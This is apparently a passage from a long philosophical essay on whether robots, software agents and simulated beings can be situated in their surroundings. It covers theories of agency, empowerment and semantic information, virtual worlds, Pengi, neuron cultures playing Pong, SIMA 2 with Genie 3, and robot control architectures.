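In 2003, Chris Dobbyn and Susan Stuart proposed a six-point definition of embeddedness, which sets out what they regard as the minimal conditions for a sense of self to evolve. They argue that a self-aware agent needs complex structures of goals that it directs itself, more than one kind of sense, and a rich range of ways to interact with its world. An embedded agent will also have or evolve a point of view, with coordinates centred on its current place and time, and be able to develop an egocentric space. A floor plan marked with the robot's own position is a first step towards this. Dobbyn and Stuart think all of this requires powerful internal representations, so they disagree with those who admire Brooks's robots for doing without them. They also reject most, but not all, virtual worlds.

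These conditions are too strong for real-time situatedness. An *E. coli* bacterium has no access to its own position, but it swims towards sugar by responding to changes in concentration as it moves, and its survival depends on its surroundings. Whether the conditions are strong enough for anything beyond real-time situatedness depends mostly on what "directs itself" means. A self-driving car has cameras and radar, a map centred on the car, and a hierarchy of goals from reaching the airport down to staying in lane, but the passenger chose the airport and the engineers chose the other goals.

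### Goals of the agent's own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, try to say what it would take for a goal to belong to the agent. They point out that most definitions of an agent rely on words such as "action" and "goal" that need defining just as much. Beer, for example, allowed an agent to pursue "internal or external goals", and an external goal may simply be the designer's. They propose three conditions, each necessary for agency and together sufficient:

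- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, but a cell makes its own membrane.
- **Asymmetry of interaction.** The system is an active source of what happens between it and the environment.
- **Norms.** The system regulates its activity by standards that its own organization generates or sustains, so it can fail by those standards. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

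Other cases show why the definition requires all three conditions. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from a distinct individual and from her own body, but they serve no norm of hers, so they are not actions. When a cat moves her kittens closer to keep them warm, the warmth meets a need set by the kittens' own bodies, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. The conditions apply to one interaction at a time, so a kitten that is not an agent when its mother warms it can be one when it goes looking for milk.

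Asymmetry is the hardest condition to make precise. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent need not dominate its interaction with the environment. It only has to change, at certain moments, the conditions under which the interaction takes place. Supplying the energy can't be the criterion, because a gliding bird gets nearly all of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. Statistics on which changes come first aren't enough to identify the agent either. A man who dives off a cliff and a man who falls off it follow almost the same path, and gravity and air determine both paths except for a split second at the edge.

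To explain where norms come from, they describe an agent as a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other in the network, enables at least one other, and would die out in isolation. The network also depends on conditions in its environment, and the system is an agent if it adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. Chemical reactions in a cell are the clearest example, but on this definition the processes can also be habits or patterns in the brain. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that being alive is not among the three conditions, and asks whether a person joined to a machine, or a group of people, could therefore be an agent. Barandiaran has since extended the approach in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), which traces agency from protocells that maintain themselves up to human autonomy.

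Read literally, the definition seems to make the steering robot from the office an agent. Its controller runs on the battery, the motors need both the battery and the controller, and the battery stays charged only if the motors take the robot to the charger. Each of these processes stops without the others, and turning towards the beacon helps to keep them all going. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably disagree that the robot is an agent. They think people usually call robots agents only because the parts hold together and the whole does something useful for its designer. In a footnote they add that the regulation must come from the system as a whole, and that a subsystem following a fixed norm counts as an outside constraint. The robot's controller is such a subsystem. But they say this requirement is implicit in the definition and hard to spell out fully, so the case against calling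 the robot an agent depends on the least developed part of the theory.

In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) raises a more general doubt about whether agency is a real characteristic of certain systems or something people ascribe to them. If it is only ascribed, there may be no fact beyond that ascription about whether the robot is an agent. Even if agency is real, it doesn't guarantee referential situatedness, because the bacterium is an agent on this definition and need not have thoughts about sugar.

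### Coupled equations

Randall Beer set out a mathematical version of coupling in 1995. He treated the agent and the environment as two dynamical systems, meaning systems whose states change over time according to a rule. With *x* for the agent's state and *y* for the environment's, in slightly altered notation:

> d*x*/d*t* = *A*(*x*, *S*(*y*))
>
> d*y*/d*t* = *E*(*y*, *M*(*x*))

*S* describes how the environment affects the agent through its senses, and *M* how the agent affects the environment through its movements. For a simple case, let a robot drive straight towards a chair. The gap between them is *g* metres, the robot's speed is *v* metres per second, and its controller adjusts the speed to stop half a metre away:

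> d*g*/d*t* = −*v*
>
> d*v*/d*t* = 4(*g* − 0.5) − 4*v*

If the robot starts at rest two metres away, it speeds up, slows down and settles half a metre from the chair without ever getting closer. If the controller instead uses a stored distance of 2 metres in place of the current value of *g*, the second equation becomes d*v*/d*t* = 6 − 4*v*, the speed rises towards 1.5 metres per second, and the robot hits the chair after about 1.6 seconds. The robot's motion still changes the gap but no longer depends on it. This is the planner's mistake in mathematical form, and it shows that the equations can capture real-time situatedness quite well.

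They cannot tell us which coupled systems are agents. If *x* is the shape and temperature of the granite and *y* is the flow of air around it, equations of the same form describe the outcrop. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add a third equation to a similar pair:

> Δ*p* = *H*ₜ(*x*)

Here *p* stands for some of the conditions that govern the coupling, and the equation means that the agent's own state changes those conditions over a limited time *t*. The ground holds a diver up before he dives. A few muscle movements replace that condition with free fall, and he then falls according to the same equations as the man who slipped. The same movements on a lawn would produce only a small hop, so the change depends on the surroundings as well as on the diver.

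One difficulty is that a modeller can often treat a quantity either as a condition or as part of the state. If she treats *p* as part of the state, the extra equation becomes another ordinary coupling and the asymmetry disappears. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints, such as a body's relation to the edge of a cliff, are hard to treat this way, but they accept that their account of asymmetry is incomplete.

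### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a number that someone can calculate for a given agent in a given place. They called it empowerment, and it measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it senses later:

> empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* is the action or sequence of actions, *S*′ is the later state of the sensors, and *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each action. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*′) is the number of bits of information that the later sensor state gives about which action the agent took. It equals *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*), the uncertainty about the sensor state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. We use the *p*(*a*) that makes this value highest, even if the agent never chooses its actions that way.

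Suppose a robot can move north, south, east or west, the moves always work, and each leads to a different sensor reading. The best policy is to choose each move a quarter of the time, and empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the robot is in a corner where two moves give the same reading, only three results are distinguishable and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Noise lowers it as well. Let an agent have two actions, and let its sensor register the wrong one 10% of the time. Choosing each action half the time gives the highest value:

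> 1 − (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

The outcrop has no actions to choose between, so its empowerment is 0. The crated robot's empowerment is also 0, because nothing it does affects its disconnected sensors.

Empowerment is correctly zero for the rock only because we decided beforehand that the rock has no actions. Quick and Dautenhahn counted the rock's possible states as ways of affecting the wind. Someone who called those states "actions" and the rock's later surface temperature a "sensor reading" might get a figure above zero. Calculating empowerment requires a list of actions and sensors, which is hard to draw up using the verbal definitions.

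Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the agent does with its senses. If the planner had the same wheels and distance sensors as the steering robot and started in the same spot, their empowerment over a single move would be identical, even though one will drive into the chair. The woman in the dark room has high empowerment because she could get up and switch on the light. So empowerment measures what an agent's body and surroundings allow and leaves out most of its architecture.

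### Information that helps a system to survive

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert (2018) looked for the information that matters to the system itself. They start from the correlation between a system and its environment, scramble it, and calculate how much worse the system does later. Their measure of doing well is called viability, *V*:

> value of the information = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled)

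They define viability as the negative of the entropy of the system's state, so it falls when an organism dies and its matter spreads over a wider range of states. A simpler proxy is the chance that a robot will still be running in an hour.

Suppose the charger is equally likely to be in the left or right half of the office, and the robot's memory always holds the correct side. The robot drives there and keeps running. Scrambling means keeping the same memories and charger positions but pairing them at random. The robot then goes to the wrong side half the time, and when it does, its battery runs out. Its chance of still running drops from 1 to 0.5, so the information was worth 0.5 on this scale.

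The memory might also record whether the walls are blue or white. The robot then shares two bits of information with the office, but scrambling the colour would not reduce its viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the amount of semantic information as the smallest amount of correlation that preserves the system's full viability, which here is one bit. Granite lasts for ages but has no semantic information, because it would last just as long if someone scrambled its correlations with the weather.

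Semantic information comes closer to referential situatedness than coupling or empowerment does, since it picks out the facts that make a difference to the system. But a system can have semantic information about a fact without having thoughts about it. The thickness of a fox's coat is correlated with the season, and some foxes would freeze if we scrambled that correlation, but the coat isn't a thought about winter. Thoughts can also contain almost no semantic information. If we scrambled the beliefs about the timetable held by the woman worrying about her train, she would miss it but almost certainly wouldn't die. Measured by her survival, those beliefs contain practically no semantic information, yet they are plainly about a train. We could count catching the train as part of her viability, but then we would be using her goals to define the measure that was supposed to explain them.

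### A robot and a game character with the same scores

A game character on a grid can also move north, south, east or west. If each move works and the program gives the character a different reading for each square, its empowerment is 2 bits, the same as the robot's. The program can calculate the character's speed and its distance from a simulated chair with the two equations above, and the character will stop half a metre short of the chair. If the character must find a charger on its left or right to stay in the game, a correct memory of which side is worth 0.5 and contains one bit of semantic information, provided we count staying in the game as viability.

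Empowerment depends only on how probable each sensor state is after each action, and semantic information depends only on probabilities and a choice of what counts as viability. Two systems with the same probabilities and the same choice therefore get the same score, whatever they are made of. This lets engineers test a design in simulation before they build it.

It also means that somebody who thinks the robot is situated and the character is not must appeal to something the numbers don't measure. She might say that a computed grid doesn't count as surroundings, or that the character's survival matters only to the player. But the robot's owner may be the only one who cares whether it keeps running, so her second reason might exclude the robot too. She could also appeal to their pasts, as the robot may have learned where the charger is while a programmer typed the answer into the character's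 memory. The scores would not depend on that difference, or on whether either of them had any experience.

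## Can an agent be situated in a virtual world?

The game character with the same scores as the robot moves around a computed grid. The grid is a virtual world, which Chalmers defines in *Précis of Reality+* as an interactive, computer-generated environment. Some researchers think an agent can be situated in a virtual world as well as in any other, some think it can be situated only in virtual worlds very like ours, and some think it can't be situated in any virtual world.

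### From file systems to physical robots

The computer scientist Stan Franklin thought software could be embodied without a physical body, even in a world unlike ours. *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (Franklin, 1997) defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time to pursue its own agenda and affect what it will sense later. One of his examples is Sumpy, a program that worked in a computer's file system. Sumpy sensed by running commands that list a directory's contents. It moved between directories, compressed some files, backed up others and suspended itself when people were using the computer heavily. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because Franklin considers the person who runs it to be the one acting.

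Sumpy's surroundings were real, since a file it compressed really was compressed. But Franklin also counts a thermostat as an agent and allows a designer to build in the drives behind an agent's agenda. His definition supports the claim that software can have real-time situatedness, though it gives no reason to think that Sumpy had thoughts about files.

The philosopher David Chalmers makes a stronger claim about the worlds themselves. Chalmers (2022), in *Reality+*, argues that virtual reality is genuine reality and that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of bits. Part of his argument concerns what words refer to:

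1. A photon is whatever plays the role that physics gives to photons.
2. In a complete simulation of our universe, digital entities play that role.
3. So in such a simulation, photons are digital entities.

By the same reasoning, a woman who had spent her whole life in the simulation would use "chair" for certain digital objects, and most of what she believed about chairs would be true. This suggests that a software agent's thoughts, if it has any, could be about digital objects. But the argument requires the simulation to have roughly the same causal structure as the world it simulates. A chair in a video game may only block the player's path, so an agent that had only encountered such chairs would have thoughts about something much simpler than a chair.

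Dobbyn and Stuart, who proposed the six-point definition of embeddedness, take a middle position. They think a genuinely situated agent has to function in real time, either in the changing world that people inhabit or in a close simulation of it. This requirement excludes Sumpy's file system and most games.

Rodney Brooks objected to simulated robots mainly as a method, though he is often cited for the view that only physical robots can be situated. In 1992 he warned that programs that work on simulated robots may fail completely on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave differently. *Virtually Impossible*, by Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, cites a survey of 82 roboticists, many of whom still saw a significant "reality gap" between simulators and the world. This gap is a good reason to test a robot outside the simulator, but it doesn't show that the robot wasn't situated in the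 simulated world. Brooks's own definition can hardly require a physical body, since it counts an airline reservation system as situated.

Stevan Harnad's objection applies to the simulated robot. He held that a simulated robot in a simulated room is one large set of symbols, which people interpret as a robot and a room. He is right that calling some of the data a chair is an interpretation. But those data also make the simulated robot stop at a certain place, and that effect doesn't depend on interpretation, because the robot no longer stops there if someone deletes the data. So the robot may be coupled to digital objects even if none of them is a chair.

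The philosopher Marc Champagne argues against Chalmers in *The Virtual isn't Real* (2024). The paper grants that someone might be unable to tell a simulation from physical reality at a given moment, but lists five differences that would remain. Programmers make the regularities of a virtual world, whereas physical reality is older than any machine, will outlast every machine, feeds living bodies, and is not an artefact. Most of these differences could be real without preventing an agent from being situated. A cruise ship is an artefact that is much younger than the sea and will end up as scrap, but a passenger is still situated on it. The point about bodies is strong for a person in a headset, who has to take it off to eat. A software agent has no living body to feed, though it depends on a physical computer and its power supply.

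### Can a person enter the agent's world?

In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind and Imperial College London proposes a test for when it makes sense even to discuss whether an unfamiliar thing is conscious. People must be able, at least in principle, to "engineer an encounter" with it, which means putting themselves in a position to interact with it in a shared world, as they would need diving gear to do with an octopus. The test doesn't depend on whether virtual objects are real.

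He also imagines a featureless white cube that astronauts find on the Moon. Scientists discover that it runs two computations. One simulates a world of objects with its own physics, and the other controls one of those objects. Engineers then work out how to add an object of their own to this world and steer it, so that a person can meet the agent inside.

A visitor can meet an agent in an ordinary virtual world with only goggles, or a screen and a game controller. The agent must then behave purposefully, which means using objects in ways that serve its goals, responding sensibly to unfamiliar objects, and still reaching its goals when the visitor interferes. For example, if the visitor puts a crate in a doorway, a purposeful agent might push the crate aside or look for another door. A character replaying a fixed patrol will walk into the crate. A chatbot that only exchanges text fails the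 test however well it talks, because a visitor has no place to meet it.

Requiring purposeful behaviour is a good test of real-time situatedness and gives some evidence of goals. It is less clear why people must be able to enter the agent's world. If the world in the cube ran a million times faster than ours, an eighty-year life inside it would take about forty minutes. No visitor could keep up, but the agent would deal with its surroundings exactly as it would at a slower speed. Shanahan mentions differences in timescale as a complication and sets them aside. He could reply that he is explaining when the language of consciousness applies, and that there is no hidden fact about the agent for his test to miss. That reply fits his philosophy of language, but it means that his test does not define situatedness.

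### Which features of physical surroundings are essential?

The fast cube shows that real time can't mean human time. Whether an agent acts in real time depends on how fast the world changes compared with how fast the agent can respond. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and takes 0.2 seconds to react to what it senses travels 0.3 metres before it responds. If a simulation runs the robot and its surroundings a hundred times more slowly, the delay becomes 20 seconds and the speed 0.015 metres per second, so the robot still travels 0.3 metres. If the simulation instead stops whenever the robot's program is calculating, the robot travels no distance before it responds, however long the calculation takes.

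Real-time situatedness therefore requires a world that doesn't wait for the agent, but an agent can have thoughts about its surroundings even if they do wait. For example, two people who play chess by post can take a week over each move and still think about the position on the board.

Both require independence from the agent's beliefs, because without it the agent could not be wrong about its surroundings. Someone making up an imaginary house can't discover that she was wrong about where its front door is. Most games meet this condition, since the program keeps track of where the door is whatever the character remembers. Champagne objects that people can change the settings of a virtual world, whereas physical reality is "a setting without settings". But this objection requires the world to be independent of everybody, and hotel guests are still situated in the hotel even though its manager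 can change the temperature and move the walls.

Champagne also denies that virtual objects affect one another. When one fighter in a video game punches another, the computer draws the punch and then the recoil, and neither picture causes the other. This is true of the pictures, but in the computer's memory, the position of the fist at one step can help determine the state of the other fighter at the next. That is a causal connection, although it passes through a processor. Wiese thinks that such an indirect connection might matter for consciousness, but an agent can still sense and act on what is stored.

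Physical things also have more detail than anyone has noticed. A person can weigh a chair, smell it, burn it or put a splinter of it under a microscope. The designer of a virtual chair has to decide what it can do, and Champagne cites Jesper Juul's suggestion that there may be too many possible interactions to list. Kugele and colleagues say that most virtual environments today support a poorer world of experience than a tick's, because they focus on vision and leave out touch, smell, temperature and humidity.

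The tick also shows that an agent doesn't need inexhaustible detail to be situated. According to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, only three of a passing mammal's effects act as stimuli for a tick. Removing every feature of the forest that never affected the tick would not make it any less situated. An agent does need some detail it hasn't yet taken in, or it would have nothing to find out, but the amount depends on the agent. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues, 2023) reproduces Allen Newell's criteria for human-level cognition, which include perceiving "an immense amount of changing detail". That requirement is reasonable for an artificial human but excessive for an artificial tick.

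Many actions in the physical world can't be undone, such as smashing a lamp, but some can, such as moving a chair. Virtual worlds can also contain both kinds of action, and a player in a shared online game usually can't return everyone else to an earlier moment. Lasting damage gives an agent something to lose, which may matter if an agent's own goals have to come from the need to survive. But an agent could sense, act and be mistaken even in a world where every action could be undone.

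A reset is different because somebody outside the world restores an earlier state. If an engineer resets the world and the agent together, the agent can't tell, and between resets it deals with its surroundings as it would in a world that was never reset. If the engineer resets only the world, the agent is like a laboratory robot that a technician carries back to its starting point every evening. The agent has surroundings in both cases. But resetting the agent deletes whatever it has learned, so frequent resets of the agent can keep it from building up much individual history. They are a bigger obstacle to biographical situatedness than to the real-time kind.

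### Pengi and the bees

In 1987 Philip Agre and David Chapman, at MIT, described a program called Pengi that played the arcade game *Pengo*. The player controls a penguin chased by bees through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin and the bees can both kick blocks, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits. The bees move partly at random, so a long plan soon goes out of date.

Pengi made no such plans. It kept checking for things in the game that were relevant to what it was doing, which Agre and Chapman described with phrases like "the bee that is chasing me" and "the block I am kicking". They called these representations deictic because, like "here" and "you", they pick things out by their relation to the agent. If another bee takes over the chase, the same representation picks out that bee, so Pengi doesn't need a separate name for each one. The early version they described played badly,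 but nearly in real time.

Pengi is good evidence that a program can be situated in a video game in the real-time sense. It also has a simple point of view, which the planner with its unmarked floor plan lacks. But its programmers decided in advance that the world contained bees and blocks, and a simulated visual system supplied these categories. Riegler calls this the PacMan syndrome. Pengi also does only moderately well on Shanahan's test. It would run from a bee that a human visitor was steering, but if the visitor put a ladder in the maze, Pengi could not find out what the ladder was for.

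### Neurons playing Pong

If the trouble with Pengi were that it was only software, living cells might do better in the same kind of world. In an experiment published in 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected the culture to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*, in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball.

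The choice of electrode encoded the ball's position along one axis, and the rate of stimulation, from 4 to 40 pulses a second, encoded its distance from the paddle. The difference in activity between certain regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, the culture received a tenth of a second of regular stimulation. After a miss, it received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the game started again. Kagan's team chose this feedback because the free energy principle implies that neurons should change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable.

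The team reported that the cultures improved within five minutes of play, an improvement they did not find in the control conditions. The cultures still missed often. In the paper's title, the team said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which they defined as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Fuat Balcı and many other scientists objected in 2023 that this isn't what most people mean by sentience, and that the results did not justify the claim. Kagan and his colleagues defended their use of the word and called for agreed terms. The critics have the stronger argument, because a system could adapt its responses without feeling anything, so the experiment provides no evidence of phenomenal consciousness.

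The culture seems to have had real-time situatedness, since its activity changed what it sensed next. But nothing suggests that it had thoughts about a ball. If a different task had produced the same stimulation and feedback, the culture could not have told the difference. Only the experimenters knew that the task was *Pong*, just as only the spectators understood Clever Hans's taps as sums. So living neurons don't guarantee referential situatedness, though this world was far too simple to show what they might achieve in a richer one.

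Forough Habibollahi and colleagues reported in 2023 that activity in the cultures came closer to a critical state during the game. In a critical state, activity neither dies out nor spreads uncontrollably. Being near that state was not enough for learning unless the culture also received feedback about the effects of its actions. In early 2026 Cortical Labs, the company behind the *Pong* experiment, demonstrated a culture playing the shooting game *Doom*. *Doom* is much richer than *Pong*, but it needs more software to translate between the screen and the electrodes. The more this software does, the harder it is to credit the play to the neurons.

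### Agents in generated worlds

In November 2025 Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2, an agent built on its large language model Gemini that plays commercial 3D video games. SIMA 2 receives the picture on the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it has no access to the game's stored list of objects. It can follow spoken or written instructions and explain its goals. The first SIMA, from 2024, completed 31% of complex tasks, while people completed 71%. Google DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate and also improved on games outside its training.

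SIMA 2 comes much closer than Pengi to passing Shanahan's test. It can deal with unfamiliar objects, and a person can join it in a multiplayer game and get in its way. However, its goals usually come from instructions, and when it practises alone, another Gemini model sets the tasks and scores the attempts. Google DeepMind acknowledged that it has a short memory of its interactions and struggles with very long tasks. Its language model learned from human writing before it controlled a character, so it is hard to say how much of what SIMA 2 says comes from the virtual world.

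Google DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3, a model it announced in August 2025. Genie 3 generates each new image from a description, the images so far and the player's actions, whereas a conventional game stores a map and draws the part the player can see. Genie 3 produces 24 images a second and can keep a world consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. It doesn't receive the agent's goal, so it doesn't simply show the agent succeeding. Google released a public prototype, Project Genie, in January 2026 and limited each visit to 60 seconds.

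These generated worlds can be rich in detail without that detail being independent of the agent. Suppose a conventional game contains a bookcase with twenty titles. The agent has nothing more to discover once it has read all twenty, but the titles were fixed before it looked. In a generated world, the agent might walk up to a blurred bookcase and find titles that no programmer had written. There could always be more to read, but the titles may not have been fixed until the agent came close enough to see them. If it had approached from the other side, it might have found different ones. If it leaves and comes back after the model's memory has run out, the titles may have changed.

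An agent in a Genie 3 world can be wrong about what will happen if it pushes a box, because the model determines the result. But there may be no fact about what is on a shelf it has not yet seen, which limits how far it can have true or false thoughts about that shelf. Sharing the world is also difficult, because the model would have to keep two visitors' views of the same bookcase consistent. Google DeepMind listed interaction between several independent agents among Genie 3's unsolved problems. A longer memory or a stored map would help with both problems, and the map would also make the generated world more like a traditional video game.

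### Replacing the brain, the body and the world

None of these agents shows whether a being in a virtual world could be conscious. Schilling and Krauss (2026), in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, offer an argument that starts from a being whose consciousness nobody doubts. They think that consciousness depends on a closed loop in which a cognitive system, a body and an environment keep affecting one another, and that each part could be replaced:

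1. Someone could gradually replace a person's neurons with artificial parts that do the same job, and there is no plausible point at which her consciousness would disappear.
2. A virtual body and a virtual environment could keep the loop going, as in the story of the brain in a vat.
3. The cognitive system could itself be a simulation, provided it preserved the organisation of the loop.
4. So a wholly simulated agent in a simulated world could in principle be conscious.

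Schilling and Krauss note that people already use sensory implants and motor prostheses without any sign that these disrupt experience. They also describe a simulation based on the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which researchers connected to a virtual body in a virtual environment. The simulated fly groomed itself and looked for food. They say it might be one of the simplest available candidates for studying minimal consciousness, if their assumptions are correct. They warn that such results depend on the modellers' choices about neurons, bodies and cues, and that the researchers' expectations may affect how they interpret the fly's behaviour.

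A critic can object to any of the first three steps of the replacement. Searle would object to the first, because he thinks an artificial neuron could pass on the right signals and still lack the causal powers that produce experience. Existing implants don't refute him, since they leave most of the brain in place. Chalmers's argument about fading experience is a better reply. If experience faded as the artificial parts went in, the person would still sincerely say she saw a bright red apple when her experience of it was almost gone. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience, but he doesn't prove that it's impossible.

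Seth would object at the second step if the replacement removed the regulation of a living body. The brain in a vat is not a counterexample, because it is still alive and something has to feed it. Schilling and Krauss concede that the thought experiment begins with a conscious biological brain and can't by itself establish consciousness in a simulation. They also accept that biological regulation might matter in a way that a simulation doesn't capture, but note that nobody has identified a biological mechanism that consciousness uniquely requires.

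The third step is the best place to stop. An engineer can replace neurons one at a time with silicon parts that act directly on their neighbours. Moving the whole pattern into the memory of an ordinary computer is a different kind of change, and Wiese's causal-flow condition rules it out. The plausibility of the earlier replacements doesn't make this move plausible. Schilling and Krauss themselves say that building a mind from other materials and simulating one are distinct questions.

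They predict that gradual replacement will not abruptly change markers of consciousness, such as the stability of the agent's self-model or its ability to monitor its own thinking. But these markers measure what a system does, and the replacement parts are supposed to do what the originals did. If they do, the markers should hardly change, whether or not the experience survives.

The argument is much more convincing about real-time situatedness than about what the agent's thoughts refer to. Real-time situatedness is a matter of how the agent and its surroundings interact, so if every replacement preserves how the agent senses and acts, and how its surroundings respond, the agent at the end is as situated in real time as the person was at the beginning. But someone who moved into a virtual copy of her street last week would presumably still mean the old street when she thought of home, even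 if she hadn't noticed the move.

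## Which control architectures connect an agent to its surroundings?

A control architecture is the part of an agent's organisation that turns what it senses into what it does next. Engineers and philosophers have proposed several that might connect an agent to its surroundings. They are easiest to compare by following each through one cycle of sensing and acting. Nearly all of them give an agent some real-time situatedness, but it is much less clear whether any of them gives it thoughts about its surroundings.

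### Layers without a central model

Before the mid-1980s, most mobile robots modelled the scene, planned and then moved. In 1986 Brooks proposed dividing the control system into layers instead, each handling one behaviour. The bottom layer of his robot Allen read a ring of sonar sensors and moved the robot away from anything nearby. The middle layer chose a new direction to wander about every ten seconds, and the top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them. Higher layers could override some signals in lower ones, but the lower layers kept running, so Allen still dodged people while crossing a room.

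Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in the same laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from people's offices. One part of its controller drove the robot towards anything that looked like a table, and another turned it to face anything shaped like a can. Neither part sent a signal to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and extended the arm once they stopped. The fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them, and the arm then pulled back. If someone had put a can in Herbert's hand, the robot would have skipped the earlier steps and carried it off.

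Brooks summed up the idea by saying that the world is its own best model. The robot Herbert had no plan that could go out of date, because each step depended on its surroundings at that moment. But a can behind a closed door had no effect on Herbert, so it is hard to see how the robot could have thought about it.

Matarić's robot Toto also had layered control, and it could navigate to places out of sight. It set up a small process for each landmark it found and linked the processes for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, activation spread from that landmark's process through the network, and the robot moved in the direction the activation came from. It seems clear that Toto had a map, though no single part of the program contained the whole layout. Layered control therefore doesn't rule out an internal model, and Toto's success suggests that a robot needs one once its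 goals lie beyond the range of its sensors.

### Knowing how movement changes what one senses

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued in 2001 that perceiving is a skill. A perceiver has mastered sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which its sensory input changes as it moves. Suppose a robot sees a plate from the side, so its camera image is an ellipse. If the robot moves above the plate, the ellipse will widen into a circle, and if it moves closer, the image will grow. A robot with the skill expects these changes and can use them, for example by moving above an object to find out whether it is a round plate or an oval dish. On this account, seeing the plate as round consists in having and using this knowledge, and doesn't require a picture of the plate in the head.

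The best-known evidence comes from Paul Bach-y-Rita, who from the late 1960s gave blind people a camera that turned its picture into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. Those who moved the camera themselves came to perceive objects in front of them, while those who couldn't move it mostly felt vibrations on their skin. The experiments are good evidence that people need to control their movements to learn to perceive things this way. They don't show that someone who has already learned has to keep moving. Scott Smith stayed conscious while completely paralysed. O'Regan and Noë can accept this case because Smith still knew how his sensory input would have changed if he had moved.

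O'Regan and Noë also recognized that mastery alone is not enough for consciousness. A guided missile tracking a plane has a simple form of this mastery, because its controller uses the fact that the plane's image grows when the missile speeds up and shifts sideways when the missile turns. They argued that a perceiver is aware of what it sees only if it also uses this mastery in thinking and planning.

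O'Regan turned the theory into a proposal for a robot in *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011). The robot's sensory input would have to be rich in detail and change when its body moved. The input would also sometimes have to change without the robot doing anything, because the robot doesn't fully control the world. Sudden changes, such as a flash or a bang, would have to grab its attention. O'Regan thinks these features explain why seeing a plate feels different from remembering one, since closing one's eyes or moving one's head doesn't affect the memory. The robot would also need a self, meaning knowledge about itself and its place among others, and the ability to use its input in decisions and conversation. He holds that meeting these conditions would be enough for the robot to feel.

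His conditions on sensory input are a good specification for an agent that deals with a world independent of it. The proposal distinguishes the robot from the missile by giving the robot a self that thinks and plans, but the theory of sensorimotor contingencies doesn't explain how to build such a self.

### Models of the world and of the agent's own body

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism could act intelligently if it carried a small-scale model of reality and of its own possible actions. Holland based the design of the robot CRONOS on this idea. He argued in *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007) that the best way to represent possible actions is to let a model of the agent interact with a model of the world. To pick up a cup, the robot would simulate several reaches, choose one that didn't knock the cup over, and then move its real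 arm. The system was still incomplete in 2007, so Holland had no results for the whole cycle.

Chella's museum guide robot, Cicerobot, had a more detailed design, which Chella, Marcello Frixione and Salvatore Gaglio presented in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005). The design's lowest level turns camera data into simple three-dimensional shapes, and its highest level stores facts in a logical language. Between them is a "conceptual space", in which each point represents a shape and its motion. A hammer needs two points, one for the handle and one for the head.

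Cicerobot plans by moving through this space:

1. It represents its present situation and its goal as arrangements of points.
2. It works out which situations would follow from the actions now open to it.
3. It picks an action, for example the one whose result lies closest to the goal.
4. It imagines having done this and starts again from the imagined situation, until the plan is complete.

When the robot acts, it compares the image it expected with the one from its camera. If a visitor steps in front of the robot, the two images no longer match. Chella and Manzotti contrast this comparison of whole images with ordinary feedback control, which uses only a few quantities such as position and speed. The planner in the office also had a model, but it never made this comparison.

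In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a robot that had to work out how its own body was put together. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and tilt sensors. After each movement, it recorded how far its body had tilted and generated several models of its body that could explain the readings. It then chose a next movement for which the models predicted different tilts. It found the right body plan more often this way than by choosing movements at random. After sixteen movements, it used the best model to plan a way of walking, which it then tried on the floor. When the team removed part of a leg, the readings no longer fitted the model, so the robot revised it and found a different gait.

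This is stronger evidence for a self-model than the labels in a diagram, because the robot made the model from its own movements and then used it to walk. The model could also be wrong about the leg, and contact with the floor corrected it. An agent must be able to be wrong about a thing to have thoughts about it. But the robot modelled hardly any of its surroundings, and its designers had chosen walking as its task.

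Robot self-models also leave out much of what an animal senses. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, point out that many robots track the position of their limbs but few have any equivalent of interoception, the sensing of processes inside the body. They add that few have artificial skin, which would give them a clearer boundary between body and world. Engineers who want to add interoception usually turn to designs in which the robot regulates its own internal states.

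### Looking for models inside a trained agent

In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) examined whether agents learning a task would form a self-model or a world model that nobody had designed into them. They took the question from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who holds that a basic form of consciousness, "core consciousness", involves representing oneself, the world and how each affects the other.

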